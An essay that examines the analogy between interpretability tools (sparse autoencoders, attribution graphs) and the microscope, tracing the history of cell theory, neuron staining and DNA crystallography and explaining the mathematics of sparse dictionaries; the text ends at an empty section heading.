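# The microscope analogy: what the history of scientific instruments suggests for interpretability tools

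## What the comparison with the microscope claims

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Developers don't write a network's abilities by hand. They design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, and the resulting network works whether or not anyone knows how. Interpretability researchers try to find out how, using software they have written to examine what happens inside a network while it runs. Many of them call this software a microscope. Software counts as an instrument if the term is used broadly, for any device or procedure that turns an object's hidden state into something a person can read. The name also implies that, just as the microscope let biologists discover cells, a good enough tool might lead to a similar discovery about neural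 networks.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), a group then mostly at OpenAI, made that argument at length in their essay *Zoom In*. They begin with a pattern in the history of science, in which a new tool occasionally lets scientists see the world in finer detail and a field grows up around what they see. Microscopes led to the discovery of cells and then to cellular biology. X-ray crystallography, which infers the arrangement of atoms in a crystal from the way the crystal scatters X-rays, helped to reveal DNA and led to molecular biology. They stress that the new fields were more than precise versions of the old ones. Cellular biology studies different objects from zoology, so a zoologist would not arrive at it just by looking harder at animals. They then ask whether the study of neural networks has reached a similar, "albeit more modest", turning point.

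Olah and colleagues proposed that single neurons, and even single connections between neurons, were worth thousands of hours of study. Most interpretability work of the time looked instead for a simple explanation of everything a network does.

### Networks, neurons and features

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers, each made up of many small units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, a neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (a number fixed by training), and adds up the results. It passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is called the neuron's activation, and the word also refers to the list of these outputs for a whole layer. Activations change with the input, so a particular network running on a particular input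 is the specimen, like the tissue slice under a microscope.

A feature is a property that the network represents and uses, such as a curve at a certain angle in an image or the fact that a sentence is about Texas. Some neurons seem to represent a single feature, but many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions, where a direction is a fixed mixture of neurons.

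A toy case shows how this could work. Take a layer of two units whose activations may be positive or negative, so that any state of the layer is a point on a plane. Two features could have one axis each. Three features also fit, as three arrows of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its own arrow gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −½, which a neuron in the next layer cuts off at zero, so no information is lost. If two features are present together, each reads ½ instead of 1, and the readings become less accurate. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rarely present at the same time. Accordingly, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis with the condition that each feature is active only sparsely.

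If superposition is right, individual neurons will mostly show mixtures of features, and researchers need a tool to separate them. A sparse dictionary is a second model that learns to rebuild a network's activations by combining a few entries at a time from a long list. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, matches one feature. An attribution graph is a diagram of which latents contributed to which others, and to the output, while a language model processed one prompt.

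### How the comparison has been used

In 2020 neither tool was in general use on language models, and Olah and colleagues worked directly on neurons. They proposed three claims, modelled on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, although one of Schwann's was badly wrong. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small sub-networks that carry out recognisable steps, such as assembling a car from wheels and windows. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called all three claims speculative, and their evidence for the third was only anecdotal, mainly a couple of simple visual features that kept turning up. They still wanted the work to count as natural science, meaning that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change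 when the weights change, and that the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

OpenAI's *Microscope*, released the same year, takes its name from the comparison. It is a collection of pictures of every significant neuron in a small set of much-studied vision networks, which OpenAI likened to the model organisms of biology. Each neuron has its own link. If somebody claims that a neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars using input from a wheel detector and a window detector, anyone can look up all three neurons in seconds rather than minutes. That makes *Microscope* closer to a published atlas of slides than to an instrument. It helps people check claims about a neuron, but is less useful for checking the pictures themselves, because every observer sees pictures made by the same method.

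Five years later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the comparison to language models. It used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the lightweight production model of the AI company Anthropic. Its introduction compares training, which produces intricate mechanisms from simple algorithms, to evolution, which produces intricate organisms from simple principles. It also compares the new tools to the microscope, which let scientists see cells. The tools let researchers see features, which may be the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of organisms.

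They immediately warn against taking the comparison too literally. Cells are well defined, they write, while their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and keeps evolving as the tools improve. The evolution is more troubling than the fuzziness, because if the idea of a feature shifts with each new version of the tools, it becomes hard to tell how much of a feature the tools found and how much the tools added. They also use the comparison to explain the limits of their work. Like any microscope, their tools can reveal only so much, and the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

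Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for a wider public, used the phrases "a kind of AI microscope" and "AI biology". The vocabulary has since spread to automated research. *Mechanist* (2026) presents its system as a scientific instrument that designs and runs its own experiments on AI models, using a library of 32 analysis methods.

In the comparison that Olah and Lindsey draw, the network is the specimen and the interpretability tool is the instrument. In a related idea, "microscope AI", the trained network is itself the instrument, and people inspect it to learn about the world that its training data describe. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described microscope AI as a possible alternative to AI agents, since a system that people only inspect takes no actions of its own. Sharkey and colleagues mention, for example, researchers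 who extracted new chess concepts from the game-playing network AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. Microscope AI requires a working interpretability tool, but the tool alone is not enough, because, as *From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes, interpretability interprets the model rather than the world. A network can predict its data well in a way that has little to do with how the data came about, so anything people find in it is only a hypothesis about the world until outside evidence supports it.

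### Three claims in one word

Calling a tool a microscope suggests that new instruments open new sciences, that the tool shows things that are really there, and that the discoveries an instrument leads to prove its worth. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, a bathroom scale measures something real but hasn't opened a new science.

Only history can support the claim that new instruments open new sciences. The examples that Olah and colleagues give are all successes: cells, DNA, atoms, subatomic particles and neuroscience. The list doesn't show how often a new instrument led nowhere, or how long the successful ones took. Even a reliable pattern would apply only to instruments in general, leaving open whether sparse dictionaries belong with the microscope or with the many forgotten devices.

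Whether an instrument shows what is really there depends on the particular tool and specimen, so it can't be determined from the history of optics. Olah and colleagues tested this for one family of neurons, the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They generated images that strongly activate these neurons, and the images contained curves. They examined which photographs the neurons respond to, tested them on synthetic curves at many angles, and rotated images to see one detector stop responding as the next began. They found a curve-detecting procedure in the weights and checked that later neurons use the output where curves matter. Finally, they set weights by hand based on their own understanding and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They concede that some rare other stimulus might also activate these neurons. This is about as good a case as the field had in 2020, and it took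 many kinds of evidence to support a single, fairly simple feature.

The gap between picture and specimen is wider for the newer tools. Lindsey and colleagues trace their graphs through a "replacement model", a more readable stand-in that only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say the graphs therefore supply hypotheses about the original model, which they test by changing its activations. Anthropic concedes that some of the mechanisms in the pictures may be artefacts of the tool that do not reflect what happens in the original model. This is easy to forget because Lindsey and colleagues use "features" for both the units of the replacement model and the concepts inside Claude, so a reader can mistake a claim about the replacement model for a claim about Claude. "Latent" is the safer word for the tool's units because it leaves open whether anything in Claude corresponds to them.

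Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate tool. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between information that an observer can recover from a network's activations and information that the network uses. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. A researcher whose instrument correctly detects such a property would be wrong to treat it as part of the mechanism.

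Lindsey and colleagues hold that qualitative investigations are the best judge of their method, just as a microscope's usefulness ultimately depends on what people discover with it. This standard is attractive in a young field because researchers can use it before they agree on a theory of features. But a discovery only counts if it is true, and a surprising artifact of the tool at first looks just like a real discovery. The record of discoveries therefore cannot replace checks on whether the tool's pictures are right, and partly depends on them. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are success cases and a biased sample, and that although many results surprised them, they had not registered their expectations in advance.

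### Are features anything like cells?

The comparison could also fail at a more basic level. A cell has a boundary, maintains itself and makes more cells, which is a large part of why it turned out to matter so much more than the other small structures in living tissue. A feature has no boundary, and under superposition it shares its neurons with other features. It persists because the weights stay fixed, and it doesn't repair or copy itself.

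Neurons were the first candidates for the role of the cell in the analogy because they can at least be counted, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that neurons and other obvious parts of a network often fail to map cleanly onto functions. Features took their place, but Sharkey and colleagues report that the concept still lacks a satisfying formal definition. Researchers have not even settled whether networks consist of distinct parts at the level they are studying. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists the idea that complex computations arise from simpler, modular ones as one of the field's core assumptions, and leaves the task of formalizing these assumptions to a future theory.

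The natural reply is that early microscopists could not define a cell either. Robert Hooke drew cells in the seventeenth century without knowing what they were, and Schwann, who identified them as the basic unit of life, thought they formed somewhat like crystals. If biologists had waited for a definition before studying cells, they would have waited a long time. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability, where they think even confused concepts can be useful in practice.

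This seems right as an answer to the demand for a definition, but it does less to address the worry about separateness. The early microscopists lacked a definition, but they could point to the walls in a slice of plant tissue, which stayed in the same place when someone else looked. Sparse dictionaries do not yet offer anything quite that stable. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained several dictionaries independently and found that individual latents could be unstable from one to the next, while the larger regions of activation space covered by groups of latents were reproducible. Perhaps the neural network's equivalent of the cell, if there is one, is larger than a single latent, and researchers still have no good picture of it. Or the regions may have no natural divisions, and each dictionary divides them in its own way.

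## What microscopes did for biology and how long it took

The microscope has the longest record of the successes that Olah and colleagues list. Robert Hooke published drawings of cells in 1665, and Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed in 1838 and 1839 that plants and animals consist of cells. If the microscope led to cellular biology, it took 174 years to do so, which makes it a good case for studying what a new science needs besides an instrument.

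### Hooke's boxes and Leeuwenhoek's animals

In *Micrographia*, Hooke describes shaving a piece of cork smooth with a very sharp penknife, after which he could only faintly make out what looked like pores. He then cut an extremely thin slice, laid it on a black plate because cork is pale, and lit it through a lens. This time he saw rows of little boxes, like an irregular honeycomb. He counted about sixty in an eighteenth of an inch, which makes 1,080 to the inch and more than 1.2 billion to the cubic inch. Each box was about 24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long.

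Hooke wanted to know why cork is light, why it floats without soaking up water, and why it springs back after someone squeezes it. Sealed boxes of air explained all three. He found similar boxes, which were cells, in elder pith, fennel and carrots, and in green plants he saw them full of juice. He took them for sections of long tubes that carry sap, so he looked for valves between them, like the valves in veins. He found none and hoped that somebody with a better microscope would.

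Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, saw much smaller things with a simpler instrument, a single tiny lens with the specimen on a pin in front of it. He sent the Royal Society in London more than two hundred letters between 1673 and 1723, according to *Antonie van Leeuwenhoek and the dawn of microscopic observation*. One, published in 1677, gave the first detailed description of bacteria and other single-celled life. But Lane (2015) explains in *The unseen world* that later observers could not match his lenses and often doubted or dismissed his observations, which limited his influence on biology.

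Leeuwenhoek was partly to blame for the delay. In *Microscopes*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (1983) thinks Leeuwenhoek almost certainly owed his results to a secret way of lighting specimens, which he never taught to the public. The Royal Society received a set of his lenses with the specimens still mounted, but lost it after a century or so.

People also did not understand the significance of the microbes they could see. Some researchers connected them with disease within a couple of years of Leeuwenhoek's announcement, but *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023* (Robertson, 2023) reports that he rejected the idea. In 1722 he told the Royal Society that blisters on the skin, whether from sunburn, cold or infection, came from thickened blood blocking small vessels.

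Sixty years later the Russian doctor Daniel Samoilowits saw tiny animals in plague material and suspected that they were a sign of the disease. Foland (2014), in *The Body through the Lens*, tried microscopes of the period on modern samples and found that some could show bacteria, including a relative of the plague bacillus. Foland used modern slides and stains, which makes the old instruments look somewhat better than they were. Still, if Samoilowits did see bacteria, it had little effect on how doctors treated plague, because they had no germ theory to explain what he saw.

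### What was missing for 174 years

Many historians have blamed the lenses for how long microscopes took to advance biology. A compound microscope, which uses two or more lenses in a row, gave blurred images with coloured fringes at high power. In 1800, Xavier Bichat, the French anatomist who founded the study of tissues, refused to have one in his laboratory.

Joseph Jackson Lister, a wine merchant who worked on microscopes in his spare time, did much to solve this problem. Makers in Paris, Munich, Modena and London had already built lenses that largely removed the coloured fringes. Some had begun to stack several of them for more power, but only a few stacks worked well. In *On Some Properties in Achromatic Object-Glasses* (1830), Lister reported that a lens of this kind has two positions along its axis at which a point comes out free of blur. A maker who knew this could space the lenses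 so that each formed its image at the right position for the next, which raised the power without adding to the blur.

Bracegirdle (1977), in *J. J. Lister and the Establishment of Histology*, argues that Lister's instruments set off a surge of research on tissues. He compares two papers. In 1823 Henri Milne-Edwards described all animal tissues as masses of small globules, but the globules were an effect of his lenses. In 1827 Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin used the new microscope to give the first accurate descriptions of a range of tissues. Bracegirdle adds that by 1840 researchers could easily buy an instrument fit for serious work. The timing fits his argument, since Schleiden and Schwann published shortly before then.

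Bracegirdle's own examination of Lister's microscope complicates the argument, though. Its surviving lens does not use the 1830 discovery. It has a single group of three pieces of glass, arranged as François Beeldsnijder arranged his around 1791. Bracegirdle assumes that a more powerful lens has gone missing, but he also found that this weak one would have let observers see the stripes in muscle and refute the globules. So careful workmanship on an older design was enough for at least part of the new science.

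Foland goes further and finds no correlation between technical advances and microscopic discoveries in eighteenth-century medicine. Giovanni Della Torre, for instance, claimed that red blood cells were spheres. In the 1770s William Hewson showed that they are discs, using the same type of microscope with weaker lenses. Simple instruments still led to important findings in Lister's time. In 1831 the botanist Robert Brown used a single-lens microscope to recognise the nucleus, a small round body in plant cells, as a regular part of the cell.

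Specimen preparation mattered a great deal, but mostly later. In the 1820s microscopists still looked at fresh tissue that they had pulled apart or squashed until light came through it. Hacking lists the aids that changed this, including machines for cutting thin slices, chemicals that preserve tissue, and aniline dyes, which made microbes and much else visible in naturally transparent material. He dates the great leap in microscopy to around 1870, a generation after Schwann. He also thinks the microscope produced few truly memorable facts before 1860, though he concedes that this assessment is subjective. It seems harsh, since it leaves out the cell theory.

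Questions about cells also came late. Baker, in *The Cell-theory* (1953), found that most early observers described what they saw and did not ask how it had developed. Biologists paid little attention to where new cells come from until around 1800. In the same period, many were looking for the smallest unit that could carry life. A good question could lead directly to a discovery. Karl Ernst von Baer believed that mammals must begin as eggs, as chickens and frogs do, so he looked for one. In 1827 he gave the first clear description of a mammalian egg, from a dog.

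Researchers also needed a way to recognise a cell. Plant cells have thick walls, but animal cells do not, and as long as "cell" meant a box with walls, there was little reason to look for cells in muscle or skin. The nucleus, which Brown had described, gave researchers another feature to look for. Schleiden thought plant cells formed from the nucleus, and he told Schwann about it over dinner. Maienschein (2017), in *The First Century of Cell Theory*, quotes Schwann's recollection that from then on he put all his energy into showing that the nucleus comes before the cell. Schwann was wrong about the order, but the nucleus let him count very different animal tissues as the same kind of thing.

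For much of this period there was also no large community of researchers to take up a finding. Hooke complained in the 1690s that Leeuwenhoek was the only person he knew of who used a microscope for anything but amusement. In the eighteenth century many owners bought their microscopes as toys, along with a box of ready-made slides that could cost more than the instrument. By the 1820s people could build on each other's work much faster. Giovanni Battista Amici, a professor in Modena, had given up on colour-corrected lenses around 1815 but returned to them in 1824 after reading a French report on a rival's microscope. In Berlin, the physiologist Johannes Müller trained both Schwann and the two men who later corrected Schwann's work.

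The question and the community seem to have mattered more than the lenses. But good lenses became common in the same two decades that the community grew, and each probably helped the other, so it is hard to separate their effects.

### The mistake at the start of cell theory

Schwann reached the most important part of his theory by argument, not directly from a picture. In *Microscopical Researches into the Accordance in the Structure and Growth of Animals* (1839), he concludes that the power to grow belongs to each cell rather than to the whole organism, because all cells grow by the same laws and some, such as eggs, spores and the cells of simple plants, can grow on their own. A single cell usually dies when removed from the body, but he compares this to a bee dying away from its swarm. Maienschein thinks that Schleiden and Schwann did not clearly regard cells as alive, because they did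 not believe that cells reproduce themselves. This seems too strong a claim about Schwann, who gives every cell "an independent life".

Schwann's third claim, which Olah and colleagues call horribly wrong, was a mistaken account of where cells come from. He thought that cells usually form in a structureless fluid, much as crystals form in a concentrated solution. In his account, a grain appears first, and a layer of material settles around it and becomes the nucleus. A second layer then settles around the nucleus, and its outer part hardens into a membrane. The membrane grows faster in area than in thickness, so it lifts away and leaves a cavity full of fluid.

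Schwann carefully separated observation from theory and warned that later observations might overthrow his theory. But he counted the order of events, grain first and cell last, as an observation, so the warning covered only his explanation of that order. Maienschein, drawing on Baker, says that both men began with strong assumptions about what they should see and sometimes persuaded themselves that they saw it. The mistake was probably easy to make, because someone looking at a piece of tissue sees free nuclei, small cells and large cells side by side and has to work out which came first.

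Better observations already existed. Baker describes how Barthélemy Dumortier in 1832 and Hugo von Mohl in 1837 watched the cells of thread-like algae divide by growing a partition across the middle. In 1841 and 1842 Carl Bergmann recognised that a frog's egg produces cells as it splits into smaller and smaller parts. Carl Vogt described dividing cells in newts in 1842, but argued in the same book that cells ordinarily form out of fluid.

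Many biologists at the time found the evidence for cell division hard to accept because they equated the cell with its membrane. The membrane around a frog's egg stays whole while its contents divide, so by their definition no cell had divided.

Robert Remak made the general case against Schwann in 1852. Baker notes that Remak's paper reviewed what others had found and contained no new observations. Remak argued that the material inside the membrane is what matters, and that it divides. He supported the argument in 1855 with a long study of chick and frog embryos. Better specimen preparation also helped him. The Victorian Web (2017) describes how he hardened and stained the membranes of dividing cells with copper sulphate in alcohol and vinegar.

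Rudolf Virchow was still comparing cells with crystals in 1849, but in 1852 he accepted that cells form by division, and he became famous for the slogan that every cell comes from a cell. Remak eventually accused him of plagiarism. Maienschein says considerable evidence supported the charge, and Baker considers Remak's work much more substantial than Virchow's.

Olah and colleagues use Schwann's mistake to defend making bold claims that may be false. The history supports them to the extent that biologists could discard his mistaken third claim and keep the other two. But no one made a general case against that claim for thirteen years, although good microscopes were available and some of the contrary evidence predated it.

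### Golgi and Cajal

Nervous tissue was the hardest case for the cell theory (Mazzarello, 1999, *A unifying concept*). Nerve cells have long, branching fibres, and in an ordinary slice of brain the fibres of thousands of cells tangle together. In 1873 the Italian physician Camillo Golgi found a way to see individual cells. He hardened brain tissue in potassium dichromate and then soaked it in silver nitrate. For reasons he did not know, this turned a small fraction of the cells completely black, down to their fine branches, and left the rest transparent.

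Golgi concluded that the long fibres of nerve cells merge into one continuous network. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal began using Golgi's stain in 1887 and concluded that each nerve cell is separate and that its fibres end close to other cells without joining them. They shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi used his lecture to attack the theory Cajal defended.

Cajal had changed the preparation by staining his samples more than once and using embryos and very young animals, whose nerve fibres are shorter and often still lack the fatty sheath that keeps the silver out. In this tissue he could follow a fibre to its end, but he had to infer the gap between two cells. That gap is typically about 20 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre), roughly ten times too small for a light microscope to resolve, so Golgi could reply that the fibres joined where no one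 could see. The dispute ended only in the 1950s, when electron microscopes showed the gap.

### Electron microscopes and X-rays

An electron microscope forms its image with a beam of electrons and can show details about a hundred times smaller than a light microscope can. Engineers built the first ones in the early 1930s. In 1945 Keith Porter, Albert Claude and Ernest Fullam published the first electron micrograph of a whole cell. Over the next decade, these pictures revealed folded membranes and tiny grains that no one had seen clearly before. But they showed dead, dried cells in a vacuum and gave little idea of what the parts did.

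Claude had also worked on a way to find out. He broke cells open and spun the mixture in a centrifuge at increasing speeds, so that the heaviest parts settled first. Biochemists could then test what each fraction did, and microscopists could check what it contained. In this way researchers found that mitochondria release energy from food, and that the tiny grains, now called ribosomes, make proteins. Sometimes the chemistry came first, as when Christian de Duve inferred the existence of lysosomes, small sacs of digestive enzymes, from the behaviour of a fraction before microscopists identified them. Modern cell biology grew out of the two methods together.

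In X-ray crystallography, X-rays scattered by a sample leave a pattern of spots on film rather than a direct picture. The film records how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, so different structures can be consistent with the same spots. William Astbury and Florence Bell published X-ray patterns of DNA in 1938 and correctly measured the distance between its neighbouring building blocks, called bases, but did not find the structure.

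In 1952 Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling made a much clearer photograph, which strongly suggested a helix and gave its dimensions. To work out the structure, James Watson and Francis Crick also needed a theory of how helices scatter X-rays, Erwin Chargaff's discovery that the bases in each of two pairs occur in equal amounts, a chemist's correction to the shapes they had assumed for the bases, and physical models. Scientists cared about DNA's structure because experiments on bacteria and viruses had indicated that genes consist of DNA. The structure Watson and Crick proposed in 1953 suggested how a cell could copy a gene, which was a large part of why it opened a field. Around 1980, crystals of short pieces of DNA finally let researchers determine the double helix in atomic detail without assuming most of it in advance.

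### Whether instruments or ideas lead

Historians of the microscope disagree about how much of this to credit to the instrument. Bracegirdle sides with Arthur Hughes, who dated the beginning of animal histology to Hodgkin and Lister's paper. Edward Ruestow, Marian Fournier and Renato Mazzolini have argued that microscopy declined after its first great successes. Marc Ratcliff replies that eighteenth-century microscopists made advances that later historians overlooked. Foland supports Ratcliff and thinks broader developments in anatomy and medicine determined how useful the microscope was. Foland adds that many doctors of the time understood that the microscope gave them only optical evidence and could not show what a structure was for or what it caused.

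The same disagreement appears in writing about the history of science in general. Alexandre Koyré treated precision instruments as theory in material form, and Thomas Kuhn explained scientific revolutions mainly through changes in ideas. Peter Galison treated the instruments of particle physics as having their own history, with turning points that often came at different times from those in theory. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought that new tools had started new directions in science far more often than new concepts had. He suggested that scientists use new concepts to explain what they already know in a new way, whereas new tools let them discover things that then need explaining.

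Leeuwenhoek's microscope started a new direction in Dyson's sense, because it revealed bacteria that no theory of his day would have led anyone to expect. But biologists took about two hundred years to explain what bacteria have to do with disease. A tool can start a new direction and still leave its users without a science for several generations.

Later instruments changed biology faster. Crystallography began in 1912 and led to the structure of DNA about forty years later, and the electron microscope changed cell biology within about twenty-five years. Those tools entered fields that already had laboratories, journals and well-defined problems. Interpretability has laboratories and journals, and may also have well-defined problems, so there is no reason to expect it to need 174 years. However, the cases here are again all successes.

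### What to ask of a new instrument

The cases do suggest some conditions, which are easiest to use as questions:

- **Can other people get the same picture from the same specimen?** Leeuwenhoek's contemporaries mostly could not, and later generations doubted much of what he had reported.
- **Is there a way to recognise the same object in a different specimen?** Schwann had the nucleus. For sparse dictionaries the matching problem is to say when latents from two dictionaries, or from two networks, are the same thing.
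- **Does anyone have a question that the picture could answer, and do they know what the different answers would look like?** Hooke's pictures answered his questions about cork, and for a long time hardly anyone asked a better one.
- **Have researchers varied the preparation?** Golgi and Cajal disagreed for decades over one stain, and Cajal made progress by changing the age of the animal.
- **Is there an independent way to find out what the object does?** Electron microscopists had the centrifuge and the biochemists' tests. Crick and Watson had Chargaff's measurements.
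- **What happens to observations that contradict the accepted account?** Vogt published his dividing cells and went on believing that cells usually form out of fluid. A field can have good instruments and accurate reports and still need someone like Remak to go back through the reports and take them seriously.

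## How microscopes, sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs form their pictures

Golgi did not know how his stain worked, so he could not tell what his pictures were missing. Judging an instrument's picture has to start with the steps between the specimen and the picture, because each step can add or omit something. Physicists and microscopists understand these steps well for the light microscope. The equations behind sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs are also public, but more of the picture depends on the researcher's choices.

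### From living tissue to an image

A routine slide starts with a fixative such as formaldehyde, which links neighbouring proteins together and stops decay. A technician replaces the water in the tissue with solvents and then with wax, cuts the hard block into slices a few micrometres thick, and dyes them. The solvents wash out fat, so fat cells look like empty holes. The tissue also shrinks. A slice across a tube looks like a ring, and the viewer needs a series of slices to see that it was a tube. Pathologists learn these effects early and allow for them.

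Hacking points out in *Microscopes* that most aniline dyes are strong poisons, so the observer usually sees a dead cell, often one that is damaged and contains structures created by the preparation. Some later instruments work without dyes. For example, the polarising microscope shows the fibres in striped muscle because these fibres change the direction in which light waves vibrate.

The lens adds errors of its own. Hacking counts about eight important ones in a simple light microscope, including the blur and coloured fringes that troubled Lister's generation. The blur, called spherical aberration, occurs because polishing glass by random rubbing gives it a spherical surface. Such a surface brings rays to a single point only if the sine of each ray's angle is practically equal to the angle itself. The two differ by about half a percent at 10 degrees but by about 5 percent at 30 degrees,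 and a point on the specimen becomes a smear. The coloured fringes, called chromatic aberration, occur because glass bends blue light more than red, so the two colours focus at different distances. Two lenses of different glass can cancel this error exactly for one pair of colours and roughly for the rest.

Even a lens without these errors has a limit, which Ernst Abbe explained in 1873. He considered a specimen of fine parallel lines, like those on a diatom, a tiny sea organism. Some of the light continues straight through the lines, and some spreads to the sides in separate beams. The closer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The image forms where the beams meet again behind the lens. The straight beam alone carries no information about the spacing, so the lens must also collect at least the first side beam.

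For lines a distance d apart and light of wavelength λ, the straight beam and the first side beam satisfy n × d × (sin α + sin β) = λ. Here α and β are the angles of the two beams on either side of the lens's axis, and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between specimen and lens. The best arrangement tilts the light so that the two beams enter at opposite edges of the lens. Both angles then equal θ, the widest angle the lens accepts, and the finest spacing it can resolve is

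d = λ / (2 NA), where NA = n sin θ.

NA is the numerical aperture. For green light of 550 nanometres and a good oil-immersion lens with an NA of 1.4, d is 550 / 2.8, or about 196 nanometres. In air n is 1, so NA cannot exceed 1 and d cannot fall below 275 nanometres, which is why microscopists put a drop of oil on the slide. Two dots much closer together than d merge into one blur, and more magnification enlarges the blur without separating them.

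Hacking doubts that users need any of this theory. Few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, and English makers who worked from experience were still matching or beating Zeiss, Abbe's firm, in 1910. He also notes that people first explained the field emission microscope's pictures of molecules as shadows and later as effects of diffraction, but trusted the pictures both before and after the change. He is right that people can learn to read an instrument without its theory, but they learn on objects they can check in some other way. Abbe's formula also showed them that no amount of polishing would let them separate lines 100 nanometres apart in green light, which would have been hard to learn from practice.

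### How a sparse dictionary rebuilds an activation

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to the numbers in this list. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and work on one position at a time.

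A sparse autoencoder, the most common kind of sparse dictionary, takes a list of activations x from one place in the model and rebuilds it in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder uses a table of weights, W_e, with one row for each latent. Multiplying a row by the activation x and adding that latent's offset from b_e gives a score, and ReLU turns negative scores into zero. The results form z, with one number per latent. The decoder then uses W_d, in which each column is the direction for one latent. It multiplies each direction by how active its latent is, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector b_d to get the rebuilt activation x̂.

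Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses a loss with two terms. The first is the squared difference between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the activations of all the latents, multiplied by λ. Here λ is not a wavelength but a number that sets how much accuracy training will give up to keep that sum small.

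The three arrows on a plane, 120 degrees apart, show what the penalty does. Suppose a network stores three features this way. A dictionary has three latents, with these arrows as its encoder rows and decoder columns, and no offsets. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the encoder's scores are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU changes these to 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds x perfectly.

However, latent values of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would also rebuild x perfectly, because the three arrows cancel when added in equal amounts. The activation alone gives no reason to prefer either description, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so it favors the first. This kind of choice always arises when a dictionary has more latents than there are numbers in x, and the assumption of sparsity settles it. If the network does store its features sparsely, the penalty can lead to the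 right description. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* cites both theory and experiments in which a loss like this one recovered the features that had generated the data.

The penalty also makes the readings too low. If one feature is present at strength 1 and its latent has value z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the best reading is 0.9 instead of 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this shrinkage. They largely removed it by deciding which latents are active separately from estimating how active they are, and applying the penalty only to the decision. Shrinkage is probably the closest thing in a sparse dictionary to a lens error, since it has a known cause and direction, and a better design corrects it.

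A different error appears when two of the three features are present together. The encoder gives ½, ½ and 0, and the decoder rebuilds only half of x. A slower method that searched for the best latent values for each input would find 1, 1 and 0. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several such methods but chose the simple encoder, partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that are present in the activations but that the network itself cannot read. The simple encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so its abilities should be similar to the network's own.

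### What the researcher chooses

The equations don't specify how many latents the dictionary has, how sparse it should be, which part of the network it is applied to, or what text the network processes while the dictionary is being trained. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had to make all of these choices for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

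Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Bricken and colleagues had used between 512 and 131,072 on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A bigger dictionary can represent rarer concepts, but many of its latents may never become active. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents stayed inactive in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many active latents, roughly 12 million.

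They set λ, which controls sparsity, to 5. Fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. They chose this value because dictionaries with a low loss at that setting tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that it was the best choice. Other designs set sparsity directly by keeping a fixed number of latents for each input. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and the choice can matter a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on artificial data with 128 known features, where a dictionary of this kind recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents and 23.4% when it kept 50.

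Templeton and colleagues read the residual stream halfway through the model because it took less compute to process than the MLP layer and they expected to find abstract features there. Their training data contained only text, but some of the resulting latents also respond to images. The choice of text matters most for rare subjects, because a latent for something that hardly ever appears in the training data does little to improve the dictionary.

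The form of the equations is a choice. Each latent stands for a straight direction, so a dictionary suits features that are also straight directions. Suppose a network stored the days of the year as points on a loop. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dictionary can represent such a curved shape in two ways. A small group of latents can together cover the whole loop, or many latents can each cover a short stretch. In the second case, a researcher who looked at latents one at a time would find one for early March and another for late June, and could easily miss the loop.

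### How latents get their labels

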